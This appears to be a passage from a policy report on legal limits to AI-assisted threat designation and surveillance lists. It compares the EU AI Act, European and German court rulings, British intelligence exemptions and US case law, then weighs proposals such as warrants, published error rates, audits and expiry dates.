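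The limit on domestic surveillance is more relevant to threat designation than the limit on weapons, because real threats make up the smallest share of the people searched when a search covers a whole peaceful population. A supplier that blocks such searches could prevent many wrong flags. But the limit protects only one country's residents, and its effect depends on what counts as "mass" surveillance and whether the supplier can tell what a customer is doing on classified systems.

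Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Sources said that officers had used the calls to help identify bombing targets in Gaza. In September Microsoft said it had found evidence that supported parts of the report, and it withdrew some storage and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

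The withdrawal showed that a supplier can enforce its terms against an army. Its practical effect was probably small, because the Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data within days of the first article. Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists, not from its own checks. Losing the storage could have reduced how many people's calls the unit could search, but it would not have corrected any label already on a list.

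An army can also change suppliers. Assaad and Dorsey note that Google and Meta have quietly dropped commitments not to let their AI be used for weapons or surveillance. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) warns of the opposite danger, that states seeking military AI that is "lawful by design" could trust their suppliers too much. A supplier can disclose how its model performed in tests and build in the logs that auditors need, but it can't know who Adem is or whether an officer took the time to find out.

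## Rules and proposals for police, border and intelligence lists

Police and border agencies face more detailed rules than armies do, because the people they label usually have rights under data protection law and can go to court. Intelligence services are exempt from many of those rules, although they supply some of the names that police and border guards act on.

### The European ban on predicting crime

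The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others, which it classes as high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The Act uses "profiling" to mean any automated evaluation of a person from personal data. The current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still lets software support an officer's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

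Police would probably break the EU AI Act's ban if they predicted criminal behaviour solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, an example given by the British law firm Wiggin. They can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact, because the European Commission's guidelines require any other element to be real, substantial and meaningful, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban does not cover forecasts about places or predictions of administrative offences.

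It is less clear whether the ban covers threat designation, which usually infers what a person already is. Suppose European police used software that flagged Adem, the phone repairer in the earlier example, because he often changes handsets and shares a chat group with a militant. If they used it to predict that he would commit a crime, the ban would probably apply. But the police could argue that belonging to a terrorist group is already a crime, and that the software only helps them detect it.

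The European Commission's examples suggest that this reply might succeed. Its *Law Enforcement* puts software that flags possible extremists from their posts and contacts in the high-risk category, not the banned one, and its *Migration, asylum and border control management* does the same for border agencies' risk scores. The table combines the Commission's examples with Wiggin's.

| Use | Status under the AI Act |
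| --- | --- |
| Predicting crime solely from age, nationality, address, car and marital status | Probably banned |
| Flagging possible extremists from their online posts and networks | High-risk |
| Scoring travellers on their history, travel patterns and watchlist matches | High-risk |
| Using plate and journey-time data to alert guards to a named traveller | High-risk |
| Using the same data only to send a vehicle for technical inspection | Not high-risk |
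| Reading plates to find a particular vehicle | Not high-risk |
| Forecasting burglaries by neighbourhood, without profiling residents | Not high-risk |

Flagging a vehicle differs little in practice from flagging a traveller. The Commission accepts that guards may also check a flagged vehicle's passengers as a routine consequence, and does not consider that this makes the alert an assessment of a person. A European driver could therefore be questioned because of an unusual journey, even though the Act did not class the software as high-risk.

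The Commission also says that an engine that only applies written rules isn't AI, so simple rules like those in Xinjiang's police app could fall outside the Act. But if AI derives risk indicators from past data and a rule engine applies them to named travellers, the Commission treats the combination as high-risk, so an agency could not avoid the Act by splitting one system in two.

These examples come from the draft guidelines on high-risk systems that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects supervisory authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

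### Duties postponed to 2027 and 2030

Under the EU AI Act, the duties of developers and users of high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, human oversight and registration in an EU database. Systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses always count as high-risk if they profile people, even if they only prepare a file for an officer. Pfeffer concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (2026) that police data analysis tools are usually high-risk.

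Police don't have to meet these duties yet. The EU postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems already in use on that date are generally exempt unless their designs change significantly, but even unchanged systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. A police force that introduces a system in November 2027 could therefore use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. The EU's own large databases, including its visa and travel authorisation systems, must comply by 31 December 2030 if they were in service before August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

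Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them. The right has exceptions, and people can't use it if they never learn that software was involved.

The Act leaves a larger gap by excluding systems that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a system that serves both national security and police work must comply, but that the Commission has not explained how to tell the two apart. Counter-terrorism can be either national security or police work. If an intelligence service scored Adem with an excluded system and gave the police only his name, it is unclear whether the Act would help him.

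### The Court of Justice on flags and scores

In June 2022 the EU's highest court upheld the directive under which governments screen air passengers' bookings, but only by interpreting it narrowly. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) notes a "fairly substantial number" of false positives in 2018 and 2019. The judges concluded that the system's suitability depended essentially on the people who check the software's hits.

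They therefore required a person to review each case, using clear criteria so that different officers treat similar cases alike. The criteria for flagging passengers must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating evidence. For Adem, that could mean recording his trade, which explains why he uses so many handsets.

The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the judges' warning that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program flagged someone, and so deprive that person of an effective remedy. The same problem would arise with a model that developers train once and then freeze if nobody could explain its results, even though such a model might seem to satisfy the ban on self-learning systems.

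Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work so that they can decide whether to sue. If they sue, they and the judge must be able to examine the grounds and the evidence, but the state may withhold material from the passenger when state security is threatened. This exception is likely to matter most in terrorism cases, where the accusation is most serious.

In December 2023 the same court ruled on a credit score. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave that person a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The judges held that calculating the score was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the rules on automated decisions would not cover the company that calculated the score, and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

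That ruling is based on the EU's general data protection regulation, which does not cover police investigations. A separate directive for police restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. If judges interpreted the directive the same way, a decision would still count as automated if an officer approved each name in seconds. Judges would still have to decide how much an officer must contribute for it to count as a human decision.

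### Germany's limits on police data analysis

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link databases and analyse them automatically. Police in Hesse used their platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. The state governments argued that officers could not find signs of terrorism or organised crime in ever larger and more varied streams of data with conventional searches, especially under time pressure.

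The judges accepted this, but they objected in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) that police could use the power with too little reason. Police could create comprehensive profiles "with just one click" and wrongly identify innocent people as suspects because of data they had collected in another context. The laws did not separate likely offenders from other people in the files. They also permitted open searches for statistical oddities and the use of self-learning software. The judges assessed what the laws allowed, including what police could not yet do.

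To use such broad powers, police must have evidence of an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. Legislators may set a lower threshold if they restrict the data and the methods. In the judges' view, an analysis intrudes more on people's rights if it has a larger margin of error or if its conclusions are harder to trace. The ruling sets no maximum error rate, however.

Requiring an identifiable danger also raises the base rate, because officers start with evidence about a particular threat instead of searching everybody's records for anything unusual. The requirement doesn't ensure that the records are correct.

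German politicians have continued to expand the use of such tools. After the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister stressed that the judges had allowed automated analysis in principle, according to the trade publication Euro Security. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) reports that the federal and state governments have since responded with various laws, two of which already face constitutional complaints. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) argues that bills to extend the practice to two federal police forces leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning, 2026) criticises draft powers for criminal investigators because their thresholds are too low and no judge has to approve the analysis.

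### Exemptions for British intelligence agencies

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate part for the intelligence services. It bars them from making a decision solely by automated means if it significantly affects someone, unless another law authorises it. But they can set aside this rule, and people's right to see their own records, when national security requires it. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the agencies, so nobody can use it to make them disclose a system's error rate.

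In November 2026 Privacy International found that Britain still exempted its intelligence agencies from many rules even when it regulated AI, and concluded that they use AI with few guardrails or consequences. Serving or former judges must approve warrants for the more sensitive bulk datasets, and a commissioner inspects the agencies. These checks mainly concern whether an agency may hold and search the data, so an analyst could search lawfully held records and still put the wrong person on a list.

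Someone who suspects a mistake can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving that an agency holds data about him. If the tribunal does not find in his favour, it normally won't tell him whether the agency had a file on him, so a man in Adem's position might never learn which record to dispute.

### Can an alert justify an American traffic stop?

American police may briefly stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that point to a crime. The Supreme Court has said that the standard requires considerably less than a 50 per cent probability, but has not set a number.

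The US Supreme Court's most useful precedents concern written profiles of drug couriers. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), the justices rejected a stop based largely on traits such as arriving early in the morning from a city known for drugs, because a very large number of innocent travellers share them. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), they upheld the stop of a man who had paid for his tickets in cash, apparently used a false name and flown from Hawaii to Miami for only two days. These traits also appeared in a profile, but that didn't change the result because the justices assessed the facts themselves.

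By that reasoning, the words "suspicious travel pattern" should not be enough. Prosecutors would have to describe the journeys that triggered the alert, and a judge could ask how many innocent drivers make similar ones.

A score that nobody can explain is a harder case, but drug-detection dogs can't explain their alerts either. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has performed well in controlled tests, though the defendant may challenge those tests. Judges could treat software the same way, but an agency would then have to disclose how it tested the software. Software screens every passing car, not just those that police have already stopped, so an error rate that is acceptable in a dog could make nearly all of the software's alerts wrong.

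Passing the alert to local police doesn't make it stronger grounds for a stop. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), officers may stop someone at another police department's request only if that department had reasonable suspicion. If the officer saw a traffic offence, the alert matters only when the officer wants to hold the driver longer. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that police need reasonable suspicion to prolong a completed traffic stop to bring in a drug dog.

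At the border, officers need no suspicion for routine questions and searches. Stanley mentions a California grandmother whom border officers questioned about her time at local casinos, apparently because of her driving patterns.

### Appeals and AI rules in the United States

Since the Latif case, the government has told American citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the no-fly list, but it does not tell people who face only extra searches whether they are on the wider watchlist. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by 23 American citizens, finding that delays and searches at airports and borders had not deprived them of a liberty that would entitle them to a better procedure.

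The Supreme Court gave travellers some protection in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), ruling that the government cannot end a lawsuit by taking someone off the no-fly list unless it shows that it will not put them back for the same reasons. Drivers whom police stop because of licence-plate data have no comparable procedure. Officers often conceal that a tip led to the stop, so the driver doesn't know there is a record to correct.

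Rules for federal agencies' use of AI come mainly from the White House. An April 2025 memo from its budget office, M-25-21, gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing before use, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights. An agency might avoid the label by calling an alert merely a lead, and its chief AI officer can waive the safeguards. The memo does not cover national security systems.

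The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for those systems in October 2024. Its list of high-impact uses included classifying someone as a terrorist or other national security threat, if the label could affect that person's safety, liberty or immigration status. Agencies had to test such systems, guard against automation bias and keep people in charge of them. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework and told officials to review the measures taken under it. The framework addressed threat designation more directly than most rules do, but because it rested on presidential authority, a president can change or drop it without a vote in Congress.

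States have legislated mainly on how long police may keep licence plate records and with whom they may share them. New Hampshire generally requires deletion within three minutes, which makes it almost impossible to analyse a driver's habits. Virginia set a limit of 21 days in 2025, which is long enough to reveal a weekly routine. More than 80 of Colorado's 246 police agencies have contracts with Flock, according to the ACLU of Colorado's *Law Enforcement in the Age of AI* (2025). The report warns that these agencies could break a 2025 state law if they let outside agencies search their records for immigration enforcement. Limits on sharing protect immigrants from one use of the data, but they don't make inferences about drivers more accurate. Cavedon and Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, argue that the law has not caught up with the company's tools.

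### Warrants for pattern searches

Stanley distinguishes between using license plate data to investigate a suspicious vehicle and using it to generate suspicion where none existed. A warrant requirement would make police explain to a judge why they wanted to use the data to generate suspicion. The ACLU of Colorado proposes warrants for AI surveillance like those the Supreme Court required for phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

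Agencies can object that a warrant normally names a suspect or a place, while a pattern search is meant to find unknown suspects. Applications also take time. But a judge could approve a search without a named suspect if police limited it to roads and dates connected with a crime.

Such limits would mainly reduce the errors that come from searching a large population for a small number of targets. Suppose that 100 of a million drivers are smugglers, and that software flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. A search of all the drivers flags 90 smugglers and 9,999 innocent people. If a warrant limits the search to 5,000 drivers, 50 of whom are smugglers, the software flags 45 smugglers and about 50 innocent people. The share of flagged drivers who are smugglers rises from 0.9 to about 48 per cent, but the search leaves out the other 50 smugglers. The agencies' worry about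 missed threats is therefore justified, though investigators could hardly have followed up 10,000 alerts properly.

Requiring a warrant is less useful when the file contains errors. A judge who saw Adem's calls and supposed border crossings would probably approve further surveillance, because the application would contain the same mistakes as the score.

### Bans on scoring individuals

Supporters of the European ban argue that the authorities should judge people by their own actions, not by what similar people tend to do. A ban also prevents all of the software's false positives, without anyone having to measure them. The ACLU of Colorado wants to ban predictive policing tools that rely on biased historical data. That could cover nearly all such tools, because police records show where officers looked for crime as well as where it happened.

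Police forces object that a ban would make them miss people in real danger. For example, somebody could have offered help to the people on Chicago's list. A narrower ban could allow scores for offering help but forbid their use for stops or arrests. Chicago's experience suggests that this would be hard to enforce.

Officers might also replace the scores with their own profiles. Those would flag fewer people, because an officer can't review a million records, but they might be no more accurate and would leave less for an auditor to examine. A ban on AI alone would leave written rules in place. To prevent arrests based on resemblance, legislators have to restrict those arrests as well as the software.

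### Published error rates

The ACLU of Colorado wants police to publish their contracts, algorithms and performance figures, so that the public can see whether the tools work. Agencies reply that smugglers and terrorists would use the details to avoid detection. That is a good reason to keep the exact criteria secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. Germany publishes how many air passengers its patterns flag without revealing the patterns.

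Suppose a border agency's software flags 400 journeys in a year, agents tip off local police about 100 of them, and police find contraband in 15 of the cars. If the agency announces only the 15 seizures, nobody learns about the 85 fruitless stops. The agency would have to publish all three numbers, and report separately any arrests for something other than the original suspicion.

These figures would show if a threshold was too low or a pattern matched many innocent people, but not how many smugglers the software had missed. In a small programme, even the totals could reveal an operation, but the agency could publish them after a delay or combine figures from several years.

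### Independent audit

Published figures are only as reliable as the agency's own records, so supporters of audits want outsiders to check them. The ACLU of Colorado asked local police agencies in several parts of the state for audits of their AI systems. It received no audits and no confirmation that any were taking place.

An audit can change how officials use a tool. Investigators in the Netherlands found that OxRec, an algorithm that estimates whether offenders will commit another crime, had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The probation service had used it about 44,000 times a year. If that error rate was typical, about 11,000 assessments a year were wrong. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the algorithm or stop using it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. OxRec assesses known offenders, so the EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone would probably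 not have applied to it.

An audit's terms also limit what it can reveal. Officials commissioned a Fraunhofer institute to review the source code of Bavaria's police platform. Such a review can find a security flaw or a hidden function, but it can't show how often the police will suspect the wrong person. Measuring that would require an independent check of a random sample of the people flagged.

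Like armies, agencies object to revealing secret sources, and security-cleared auditors are again the obvious answer. The auditors would also need the power to choose which cases they review, or officials could steer them towards the strongest ones.

### A second source before action

A rule could forbid police to stop, arrest or deport anyone because of a flag alone. Similar rules exist for face recognition. Colorado limits the use of a match as the sole basis for probable cause, and the AI Act forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on live face recognition in public places. Supporters argue that the rule would let police use software for leads but require them to find evidence before they harm anyone.

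This proposal most directly addresses coherent but mistaken files like Adem's, provided the second source is independent. Two databases do not count as two sources if one copied the entry from the other. A minor traffic offence should not count as a second source either, because it is almost no evidence of whether someone is a smuggler.

Agencies fear that a rule requiring evidence beyond the software's flag would cause delays. Border officers may have an hour before a passenger's flight leaves, and a call to his employer could warn him or his associates. The rule could require more evidence for more harmful actions, so that a flag alone would justify checking a passport or asking a few questions, but not an arrest or a long detention. Police could still act immediately if they had separate evidence of an attack in progress. The rule would mainly hinder officers when the software was right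 and they could find no other evidence in time. No agency has published how often that happens.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date can apply to the data, the label or the whole programme. The Court of Justice rejected a general rule that let governments keep every passenger's records for five years. It allowed them to keep all records for six months, and after that only the records of passengers for whom there was objective evidence of a relevant risk. *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (Botta, 2026) argues that permanent pools of police data in Germany are unconstitutional because the laws behind them set no time limits or minimum conditions for storage. The pools contain data about victims, witnesses and bystanders as well as suspects.

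A correct label can become wrong over time. Suppose an agency correctly lists 1,000 people, and each year a fifth of those who are still threats stop being so. After five years only 328 are threats, so the list's precision has fallen from 100 to 33 per cent. If the agency has to renew each entry after two years, it will review the list when 640 are still threats.

Agencies object that some plots take years and a plotter could wait until his entry expires. They could renew an entry if they had recent evidence. Renewal should require more than the old score or a record that a border guard recognised the person, because travelling while on a list does not show that the listing is correct. Copies sent to other agencies would need the same expiry date.

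The ACLU of Colorado also proposes sunset clauses, under which contracts for AI tools would end unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. Long before 2025, such a clause would have forced officials to consider whether Quiet Skies was working.

### Notice and appeal

Supporters argue that notice would let people challenge a listing in court and correct errors that every analyst had missed, such as the borrowed phone in Adem's file.

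Agencies have a serious objection to telling people whether they are on a list. An armed group could have each member ask, then assign operations to those the authorities had not noticed. Notifying people could also reveal an informant or prompt a suspect to destroy evidence.

Delaying notice would meet part of this objection. American law already requires notice to people named in a wiretap order, normally within 90 days after the surveillance ends, though a judge can postpone it. A similar rule could require agencies to notify flagged people after closing an inquiry into them. People who had already missed a flight or been held at the roadside for an hour would need notice sooner, and telling them would reveal less because they already know something has happened.

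If the reasons have to stay secret, a security-cleared lawyer can challenge them on the person's behalf, as special advocates do in some British national security cases. After seeing the secret evidence, special advocates generally can't discuss it with the person they represent, so they might not learn that someone else had borrowed his phone unless he mentioned it beforehand. An agency could reduce this problem by disclosing the general type of evidence, such as calls from a phone registered in his name.

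Appeals mostly help people who have the time and money to pursue them, and they come after at least some of the harm has been done. The body that hears an appeal also needs the power to order corrections to every copy of the entry, as the judge in Rahinah Ibrahim's case did. Otherwise, another agency may stop the same person again.
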